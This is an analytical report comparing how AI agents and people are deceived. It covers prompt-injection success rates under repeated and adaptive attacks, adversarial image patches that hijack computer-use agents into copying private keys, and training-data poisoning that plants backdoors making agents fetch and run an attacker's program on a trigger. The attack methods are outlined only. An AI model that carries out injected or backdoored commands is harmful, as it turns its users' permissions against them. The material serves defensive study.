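This formula overestimates how often repeated attempts succeeded in Anthropic's 2025 results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, so the formula predicts that an attacker would succeed about 38% of the time within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

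The likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over scenarios that differ in difficulty. Suppose the attacks work 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios, and never in the others. The average for one attempt is still 4.7%, but the attacker succeeds in 34% of scenarios within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. These invented numbers come very close to all three measurements, though the real scenarios probably vary more gradually. Whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the average overestimates the success rate over repeated attempts, because the scenarios that withstand the early attempts are mostly the hard ones.

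Attempts also may not be independent. If an attacker sends ten versions of the same story and the model resists the first, it will probably resist several of the others. But an attacker who learns from each failure can make later attempts more likely to succeed.

The lower figure of 63% shouldn't give the company running the refund agent much reassurance. In the invented example, some agents never fail and the others are almost certain to fail within 100 attempts, and the company can't tell from the average which group its agent is in.

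### Attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a defence on fixed attacks, or on automated ones not tailored to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed how misleading this can be. The group tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For most of the 12, the success rate rose above 90%.

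Some of these defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and others are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. They use four techniques. Some add wording to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of the request. Others, such as StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. The rest filter incoming text or rely on a secret that the attacker does not know.

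The automated attacks all follow the same cycle. A program proposes attacks, scores how close each comes to working, and uses the best to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts. In another, the researchers train the attacking model, as OpenAI did to test Atlas. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand.

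The difference is clearest for two defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. On AgentDojo, a collection of mock tasks for agents, the standard fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. Contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. These counts leave out failed attempts, but together the contestants succeeded in every scenario, whereas the fixed attacks had succeeded in none.

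One of the successful attacks on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as an access check that the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not prevent this, because the agent carries out the attacker's steps as part of that request. Radware's email about the restructuring made a similar false claim about procedure.

These results show that the defences can be broken, but not that an ordinary criminal could afford to break them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and some of their methods need access to the model's internal calculations. They argue that a defence isn't secure in any deep sense if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors. That is the right standard for a claim of robustness, though a company deciding whether to let an agent issue £50 refunds may reasonably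 care how much an attack would cost. They also tested each defence separately, so their results don't show how well several would work together.

### Results for current models

Anthropic's system cards cite *The Attacker Moves Second* as a reason to distrust fixed tests, and they report results from both fixed and adaptive tests. The main fixed test comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to attack AI models. Gray Swan selected 1,804 injections by contestants that had worked on several models and ran them in 37 scenarios where a successful attack would leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money.

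Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt, 0.7% within 10 attempts and 1.0% within 15. For Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, the rate within 15 attempts was 4.8%. It was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives a lower number for the same model, 2.0% within 15 attempts, from an earlier version of the test with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. On that version, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%, and Muse Spark, the best non-Anthropic model, scored 16.5%. Between July and September, Gray Swan added scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic changed the conditions under which outsiders could test its models. The rise from 2.0% to 4.8% therefore isn't evidence that Opus 5 got worse, and July's 2.0% can't be compared with September's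 1.0% to measure progress.

The repeated-attempts formula fits some of these results much better than others. Single attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so the formula gives about 38% within 15 attempts, almost twice the measured rate. For Fable 5.1, Gray Swan recorded five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, so the formula gives about 1.0% within 15 attempts, which matches the measurement. When attacks succeed this rarely, 15 attempts usually fail even in the easier scenarios, so differences in difficulty hardly affect the overall rate.

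The ranking of developers calls for some caution, partly because Anthropic published it, although Gray Swan ran the test. Models that had been targets in the contests tend to do worse because contestants tailor attacks to them, so Anthropic's September comparison leaves them out. The test conditions did not obviously favour Claude. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their probes, while rival models may have had extra safeguards running. These comparisons cover only models available by September. Anthropic announced a newer version on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

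Attackers succeed much more often when they can practise. Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had 200 attempts at each scenario. It tested web browsing with attacks first developed against an older model, with 10 attempts at each scenario. The table gives the September results for Fable 5.1. The safeguards are probes in the first three rows and auto mode in the last.

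| Task | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

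The stronger version of Shade had trained for longer, on a wider range of attacks. Probes cut its success rate by more than three quarters, but it still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once. The probes therefore look much less effective when the attacker gets 200 tries instead of one.

Most of the coding failures came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1. Anthropic runs a separate program that looks for requests related to hacking and passes them to Opus 4.8. Coding tasks often triggered this safeguard, which increased exposure to the attacks. Against the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests and accounted for every successful attack, while no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

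Those 2,826 requests are only the ones that the hacking filter let through, so they are not a fair sample and may have been easier to handle safely. The attacker, Shade, also had an advantage against the older model. Gray Swan trains Shade on earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged on the newest. In the coding tests, it had therefore adapted to the scenarios and to Fable 5.1's predecessors, but not to Fable 5.1. An attacker trained on Fable 5.1 might do better against it.

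The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 depended heavily on the test. In July, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of coding attempts. In September, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68%, probably because more than half of the requests now went to Opus 4.8. The stronger version succeeded in 90.93%. Anthropic plans to use the stronger version as its main coding test, although it considers that attacker's advantages unrealistic. Real criminals don't know the exact set-up they are attacking, and they risk detection each time they try.

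### Coding, computer use and the type of model

Published results don't consistently show which kind of work is most dangerous for an agent. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

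In the September tests of Fable 5.1, Shade's attacks succeeded far more often in coding than in computer use. Gray Swan's fixed test of the same model found the reverse, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time in computer use and 0.3% in coding. Which kind of work is more vulnerable depends on the attacks and on which model ends up answering, so a company would have to test the particular job it has in mind.

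More capable models do not always resist prompt injection better. In July's browsing test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, compared with 0.93% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. This adds to the mixed evidence on OpenAI's expectation that intelligence will protect agents, though developers can also train some models harder than others to resist injection.

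An injection test may miss other ways to fool a model. The model behind Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most resistant on Gray Swan's fixed test, but Anthropic's separate audit found that it accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

### How often people fall for phishing

The best evidence about employees comes from an eight-month trial at UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system, described in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025). The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees, who did not know which emails were tests. They randomly assigned employees to receive either no training or one of several kinds of training material immediately after clicking. Random assignment matters because staff who volunteer for training may already be more careful.

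Training made very little difference. Trained employees failed the tests 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The researchers also found no significant link between failing and how recently someone had completed the organisation's annual security course. Most people spent a minute or less on the material that appeared after they clicked. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but the lesson may not be the cause, because people who finish such lessons may already be more careful.

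The wording of the email mattered much more. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message asking them to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy, which looked like ordinary workplace news and gave staff a reason to read it. These rates are too different to summarize as a single "human phishing rate".

Repeated attempts also worked on people. About 10% of employees clicked on a link in the first month, and by the eighth month more than half had clicked on at least one. If every employee had a 7% chance of clicking on each email, the repeated-attempts formula would give 52% after ten emails. The real chances varied between emails and surely between employees, but a 7% click rate per email can still mean that far more than 7% of staff will eventually click.

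Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 12,195 confirmed breaches, of which about 60% involved a human element, a category that includes mistakes and misused passwords as well as deception. This shows that people remain a common route into organisations, but the figure doesn't measure how often a typical employee is fooled, because the emails that staff deleted or ignored never become breaches.

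### Why the two sets of rates cannot be compared directly

Whether agents seem easier or harder to deceive than people depends on which test results are compared. Agents seem much harder to deceive if the 31% for the holiday email is compared with Fable 5.1's 1.0%, but easier if it is compared with the 57% from the strongest coding test. The hospital trial resembles a fixed test, because employees received ten emails that were written in advance and not revised when someone ignored them. The closest human equivalent of an adaptive attacker is a skilled fraudster on the telephone, such as the man who called restaurants claiming to be a police officer, and his success rate is unknown.

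The tests also define failure differently. An employee fails by clicking on a link, which may do no harm unless they then type in a password. In Anthropic's browsing test, an attack counts only if a program confirms that the injection achieved its aim. This difference makes people look worse than they should. But people also look better than they should because some hospital employees will never have opened the email, while Anthropic chose browsing scenarios in which the agent always encounters the attack.

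A person is more likely than an AI agent to notice repeated attempts at deception. A tester can attack a model 200 times in the same scenario, and the model starts each attempt with no memory of the previous ones. A clerk who received 200 versions of one fraudulent request would notice long before the last, and so would nearby colleagues. An AI refund agent would not notice unless its operator built something to recognise the pattern. Anthropic's point that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection therefore holds only where someone is monitoring for them.

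When one employee reports a phishing email, the security team can delete it from everyone else's inbox. Verizon's 2024 Data Breach Investigations Report found that 20% of people in simulated phishing exercises reported the email, including 11% of those who had clicked. If ten recipients each have an independent 20% chance of reporting a fraud, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. An employee's report may still come too late for the first victim, since Verizon found that the median time to click after opening the email was 21 seconds, with another 28 seconds to enter the requested data.

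Agents could report attacks too. Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 might ignore an injection without telling anyone, but a probe that detects the injection could alert the operator, and a developer who sees the same attack across many customers could block it for all of them. A published attack success rate doesn't reflect this benefit, because it measures only whether the attack worked on the agent that received it.

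How often an agent or employee is deceived depends as much on how many fraudulent messages they read as on the share they fall for. In an invented example, a clerk receives ten fraudulent emails a year and falls for 7% of them, while an agent that handles the post for a much larger business receives 1,000 and falls for 0.1%. The clerk is deceived 0.7 times a year on average and the agent once, although the agent is 70 times less likely to fall for any one email. Every company that deploys an agent needs to know how many hostile messages its agent will read and how much harm each successful one would do, but laboratory tests cannot supply either figure.

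## Images, text and sounds altered to mislead a model

An adversarial input, which can be an image, a recording or a string of text, can mislead a model without having any meaning, whereas a fraudulent email relies on what it says. For example, a customer could alter a photograph of an intact lamp so that the refund agent's model wrongly detects a crack. The photograph would contain no instruction, and a human clerk would see nothing wrong with the lamp.

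Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, group adversarial inputs with failures of perception rather than with prompt injection. The difference matters for defence because a perfect boundary between instructions and data would stop a hidden instruction in an email but not the lamp photograph, which the model correctly treats as data and then misreads.

### How small changes add up

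To a model, an image is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The attacker starts with an image x, whose correct label is y, and looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here f is the model, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The limit ε is the most that any single number in the input may change. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

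Developers train a model with nearly the same calculation, working out how each of its internal weights affects the loss and adjusting the weights to reduce it. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and works out how each pixel affects the loss, then nudges every pixel in the harmful direction, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats.

Tiny changes to an image are enough to mislead a model because their effects add up. Suppose a model checks photos of lamps for cracks by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adding the results. A total above zero means "cracked". Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. The attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers the others by the same amount. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score, and together they add 2. An intact lamp that scored −1 now scores +1, so the model classifies it as cracked.

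Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.02. A model can therefore cope well with grainy photographs and still fail on one whose changes were calculated to mislead it. Many real models respond to small changes roughly as a simple sum would, although they are more complex. The same reasoning applies to sound, because a recording is also a long list of numbers.

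### Attacking a model without access to it

Researchers worked most of this out between 2013 and 2018 on image classifiers, which only name what is in a picture. In the best-known example, a classifier labelled a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for a standard image file to record. Other researchers found that some altered images still misled classifiers after being photographed, and designed a patch that made classifiers report a toaster.

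The calculation needs the model's weights, which many companies keep secret. But an image that fools one model often fools another with a different design or different training data. This property, called transfer, lets an attacker prepare the image on models they own and send it to one they have never seen. The attack works better when the image is prepared on several models, because a weakness they all share is more likely to exist in the target too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made images that fooled ten classifiers at once, then tried them on two others, where the attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time.

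An attacker can also query the target repeatedly. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images that pairs of classifiers would label differently. Their search program needs only the probability a model gives to each answer. It tries a batch of images, keeps the most successful ones and varies them. Unlike transfer, this method requires many queries, which the target's operator could notice.

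### Agents that read screens

Some agents operate a computer by taking screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. Anyone who can get a picture onto the screen, for instance through an advertisement or a social media post, controls part of the agent's input.

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a post on the social network Bluesky. They wanted the agent's model, one of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models, to output a short program that would fill the computer's memory or open a pornographic website. They counted an attempt as a success only if the output matched the program exactly.

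A patch prepared for one task and one screenshot worked every time on that pair, but never on a different screenshot. Patches prepared on 12 tasks and 12 screenshots together worked on new tasks and new screens every time when the model always chose its most likely next token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it chose with the usual randomness. When the agent had to open a browser and find the website first, the rate on new screens fell to between 38% and 67%.

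After 74,000 rounds of adjustment, a single patch also worked on three Llama models. It failed on a fourth Llama model that was not used to develop it. Earlier researchers also had difficulty transferring attacks between other models that read both images and text, so the high transfer rates for image classifiers are a poor guide to how well attacks transfer between agents.

A model's output causes harm only if the harness accepts and runs it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured each stage separately in *AgentHijack*. They put patches on two kinds of web page that they controlled, and gave agents harmless tasks such as writing a short log. The attacks' aims included copying a private key, changing a settings file and stopping a service. Combining 15 attacks, two kinds of page and four tasks gave 120 cases, which they ran on each of five open models.

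| Model | Produced the attacker's text | Harness recognised the attacker's action | Computer changed as the attacker intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

In one successful attack, the agent opened a terminal, copied the file the attacker wanted and then went on to install the program the user had asked for. A user who checked only whether the program was installed would have found nothing wrong.

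Although no attack on UI-TARS succeeded, the patch influenced the model every time. The agent often clicked in the wrong place or drifted off the task, and a more competent agent might have finished the attack. On the other hand, the harmless tasks all required the agent to open a terminal, which probably made the attack easier than it would be against an agent that was only reading the news.

A patch can fail because of how a product displays or reads a page. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues' patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts in the position it was prepared for, and in none of 96 attempts across eight shifted positions. Browsers also crop, compress and rearrange pages, which disturbs the pattern. Kim and colleagues note that some computer-use agents work through accessibility interfaces, which describe buttons and text to other programs. An agent that used only those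 descriptions would not receive the altered pixels, but it could still read injected text.

In both experiments, the attacker also had the target model's weights. The experiments show that someone who knows which open model an agent runs on can hijack the agent with a picture, but they are much weaker evidence about agents built on models whose weights are secret.

How easily a user would notice a patch depends on how the attacker made it. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine-learning background looked at pairs of pictures, one clean and one altered. They identified the altered picture 94.5% of the time when it was made with one method, and 4.2% of the time with another method designed to make the patch hard to see. These viewers were looking for alterations, whereas someone who has given a task to an agent may not be watching the screen.

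Attackers can optimise text too. They can't adjust a word slightly, as they can a pixel's brightness, so they use a search program that swaps tokens one at a time and keeps the swaps that make the desired output more likely. The resulting string may look like nonsense to a person. Aichberger and colleagues cite 2024 work by Fu and colleagues that used obscured strings of this kind to make agents misuse their tools. Such a string resembles prompt injection because it arrives as text and leads to an unauthorised action, but a person reading it would find no instruction.

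### Whether the same changes mislead people

People misjudge pictures as well, as optical illusions show. Several experiments have tested whether changes calculated to fool machines also affect human viewers.

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs altered to mislead a model, each for about 70 milliseconds, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The alterations changed brightness by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is enough to notice on a screen. People made more mistakes on these pictures than on ones to which the researchers had added the same pattern upside down. The upside-down pattern degraded the pictures about as much, so loss of quality does not easily explain the difference. In another test, neither label was correct, and people chose the label that the alteration was meant to produce more often than chance would predict. But with unlimited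 time, people generally saw the right animal.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and made much smaller changes to the images. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph and asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. When no pixel had changed by more than two levels, people chose the version the attack favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the images chose that version 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was consistent across hundreds of participants, but far too weak to make a clerk see a crack in an undamaged lamp.

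Psychologists disagree about how much human and machine vision have in common. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often predict which label a machine had given to a strange image. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that people were making educated guesses from features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When Dujmović's team controlled for this, agreement between people and machines fell nearly to chance.

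The strongest evidence that calculated changes to an image can mislead people comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They calculated the changes using models specially trained to resist attack. With the largest changes in their main test, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. Results were similar for viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. Even these changes were much smaller than the usual difference between two photographs. But it is debatable whether the viewers made a mistake, because if most people see a bird in an altered picture of a dog, the changes may simply have turned it into a picture of a bird.

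### Forged documents and false colleagues

Criminals can deceive an employee with a forgery that would look genuine to almost anyone, without having to calculate changes to pixels. StratNews Global's *U.S. Charges Three Malaysian Telecom Executives Over Embezzlement* reports that US prosecutors allege three senior employees at a subsidiary of Telekom Malaysia used forged records to mislead auditors and supervisors while they embezzled more than $20 million. According to Frank on Fraud's *A Deepfake Exit Interview Unraveled Massive Insider Fraud*, the scheme was exposed after an impostor attended an exit interview by video, using software that replaced his face with that of a man who had left years earlier.

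Deepfakes, which imitate a real person's face or voice, let outsiders pose as colleagues. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, grew suspicious of a phishing message. The employee then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee set the doubts aside and sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers. The fraud was discovered only when the employee raised it with headquarters, according to Dezeen, a design magazine.

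Arup said the fraudsters had not compromised any of its internal systems. They did not need to, because the employee already had permission to make the transfers. An attacker who hijacks an agent can likewise use the permissions the agent already has.

Two surveys from September 2026 suggest that such attempts are now common, though their figures differ. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that three quarters of security leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year. *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents* (Wilson, 2026) gives a much lower figure from a US survey. The surveys covered different organisations, and a suspected deepfake may turn out to be a bad connection.

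A second employee on the Arup call would probably have been fooled by the deepfakes too, whereas an adversarially altered photograph of a lamp deceives only the model. A supervisor who opened the photograph would catch the fraud at once. A dishonest customer could avoid that risk by faking an ordinary picture of a cracked lamp, which takes less skill and would fool the clerk, the supervisor and the agent. Adversarial images are more useful to an attacker who wants something no honest picture would justify, such as a copy of a private key.

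### Practising on a copy

Attacks on a model differ most clearly from attacks on a human worker in how the attacker prepares. If the refund agent runs on an open model, the attacker can download an exact copy and test an image on it tens of thousands of times without the company learning of the failures. Aichberger and colleagues ran all their evaluations in roughly 300 hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors. An organised criminal group could rent such a machine.

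The fraudsters in the Arup case could study recordings of the chief financial officer and rehearse the call with each other. But they could not make a copy of the employee to test the call on, so they could not find out in advance which sentence would end that person's doubts.

But people do share weaknesses. An optical illusion works on most people without an attacker having to study each of them, much as an adversarial image made for one model can fool another. Gaziv and colleagues in effect used a neural network as a rough copy of human vision and designed their altered images on it. If models of human perception improve, attackers may be able to use this method more. So far the experiments concern which animal people see in a picture, which is very different from persuading someone to transfer money.

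### Training, filtering and checking elsewhere

The standard defence for image models is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer to the altered images. This helps only partly. Reznik and colleagues list four of the better classifiers trained this way, and the best was correct on 79.7% of ordinary images and 62.3% of images under a strong attack. That attack could change each pixel by at most four levels, the same limit the developers had trained for, whereas Liu and colleagues let their patches change pixels by about 32 levels.

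This training also does not give a model human judgement. Reznik and colleagues built images to make two trained classifiers disagree, then asked 60 people to label the images. The two classifiers always chose opposite labels, so exactly one of them had to match a person's answer on every image. This makes it less striking that each matched about half the time. A fairer test used 17 other trained models that had played no part in making the images. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people.

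A harness can also crop, blur or compress each image before the model sees it. Liu and colleagues' patch failed whenever they moved it, which suggests that even a small random shift could help. But an attacker who expects shifts can allow for them when preparing the patch, just as Aichberger and colleagues prepared patches for many different screens. Aichberger and colleagues propose these filters but did not test them, and they warn that the filters could also make the agent worse at its job. Heavy blurring, for example, would stop an agent from reading small print.

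A check through a second channel can work even if an altered image, text or sound has fooled the model. An employee who doubts a request for payment can call the supposed sender on a number already on file. This works because the fraudster did not supply the number. At Arup, the video call seemed to confirm the original message, but the fraudsters had arranged both.

A later group allegedly planned for employees who wanted to confirm a request. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reports US charges against three people accused of posing as chief executives and asking staff to help with confidential deals. They allegedly told the staff to contact lawyers at well-known firms, then impersonated the lawyers too. One of the accused kept a script for persuading victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues.

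A second model that checks the same photograph is a weak safeguard for an agent, because the attack may work on that model too. Aichberger and colleagues suggest a checker that is given only the user's request and the agent's next action, not the image. They have not tested this, but such a checker should flag copying a private key as unrelated to a request to summarise a web page.

This checker would not catch the altered lamp photograph, because a refund is a normal response to a customer who reports a broken lamp. The company would need evidence from someone other than the customer, such as the courier's record of damage, or it could ask for the lamp back. For a £38 lamp, the return postage and a clerk's time might cost more than the occasional fraud.

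## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

An attacker who poisons training data has to succeed only once, before the company has chosen its model, whereas a customer with a doctored photograph has to fool the refund agent on every claim. The attacker usually aims to create a backdoor. A backdoored refund agent might handle thousands of claims correctly but pay in full whenever an email contains the trigger, such as a certain odd phrase.

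Kim and colleagues class model poisoning as an internal attack, a category they call the most severe but less practical than others. Their judgment about practicality fits an attacker who edits a finished model, but most training data comes from the public web, where anyone can post.

### Where an attacker can place text

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly web pages. In post-training, developers turn it into a useful assistant by training it on smaller sets of example answers (fine-tuning) and on ratings of its own answers from people or programs.

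Outsiders contribute data at every stage of training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied this route less. Other researchers have planted backdoors by tampering with human feedback.

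Ordinary training ties the trigger to the behaviour. Training on a document adjusts the model's weights to make each next token in that document a little more likely. If a rare phrase is always followed by the same behaviour, the model learns to produce that behaviour after the phrase. Ordinary documents do little to correct this because they never contain the phrase. When the phrase appears months later in an email or web page in the agent's context window, the model produces the learned behaviour. If that behaviour is a tool call, the harness runs it.

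### From a comment box to a training set

Much of what people post online never reaches a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much poisoned text would reach one if an attacker posted automated comments under other people's articles. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, so they harmed no live site.

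They first scanned 181,857 pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. Next they ran the software that strips a page down to plain text, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived. The pages then went through the filters that the makers of Dolma 3, an open training collection, use to remove junk, non-English text and poor writing. Only 5.5% passed all three. For a page picked at random, the chance that a poisoned comment ends up in the training data is therefore

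0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to go through roughly 186,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final collection. A program can skip most of those pages because they have no comments, so posting about 6,300 comments would be enough.

The poison itself did not seem to affect whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their natural comments passed 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between these and the poisoned pages. The filters judge whole documents, so a well-written article can help a comment planted under it get through. Poison placed in advertisements never got through, because the version of the page that Common Crawl saves does not include their text.

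Real attackers might be less successful than estimated, since some websites block automated comments in ways a saved page doesn't show. Commercial developers may also filter differently. Some have another model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, the rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but left about two thirds of false claims intact.

### The 250-document experiment

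Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested that assumption by training models from scratch.

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest was trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some extra variations in the amount of clean text.

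Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a clear success.

One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably backdoor any model. With 250, the backdoor worked at all four model sizes, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

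If the percentage had mattered, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the same share of the largest model's training data as of the smallest's. Graf and colleagues estimate that this would mean going through some four million web pages instead of 186,000. Developers keep enlarging their training collections, so under the old assumption the attack took more effort with every generation of models. Under the new one, the effort stays about the same, while the developer has more text to check and the attacker has more places to put the poison.

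Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) covers attacks meant to make a model worse in general rather than plant a backdoor, and for those the share of poisoned data does matter.

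In its summary of the study, Anthropic doubts that the number of documents was ever the attacker's main difficulty. Getting even one chosen page into the training data is harder, and an attacker who could guarantee one page's inclusion could make that page longer.

The experiment left several questions open. Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that write insecure code or bypass safety rules. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would still be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, which might have removed the backdoor. When they continued training some models on clean text, the attack slowly weakened. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly notes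 that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

### From gibberish to commands

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a dangerous behaviour and included post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time without touching the model again.

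They compared two ways of writing the poison. One imitated a conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. The other stated the rule linking the trigger to the command as a routine fact, in prose resembling a technical manual or a note about a software change.

They also compared two triggers. The first was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The second was any file path containing a particular company's name. An employee's normal request at that company could supply it without further action by the attacker.

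The prose version was far more effective. For this version, the table shows the share of test prompts on which the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, measured at the end of post-training.

| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

With imitation conversations, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2% and 0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a habit of replying a certain way but not a learned "fact" about which command a situation needs. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a buyer who tested only for competence would have found nothing wrong.

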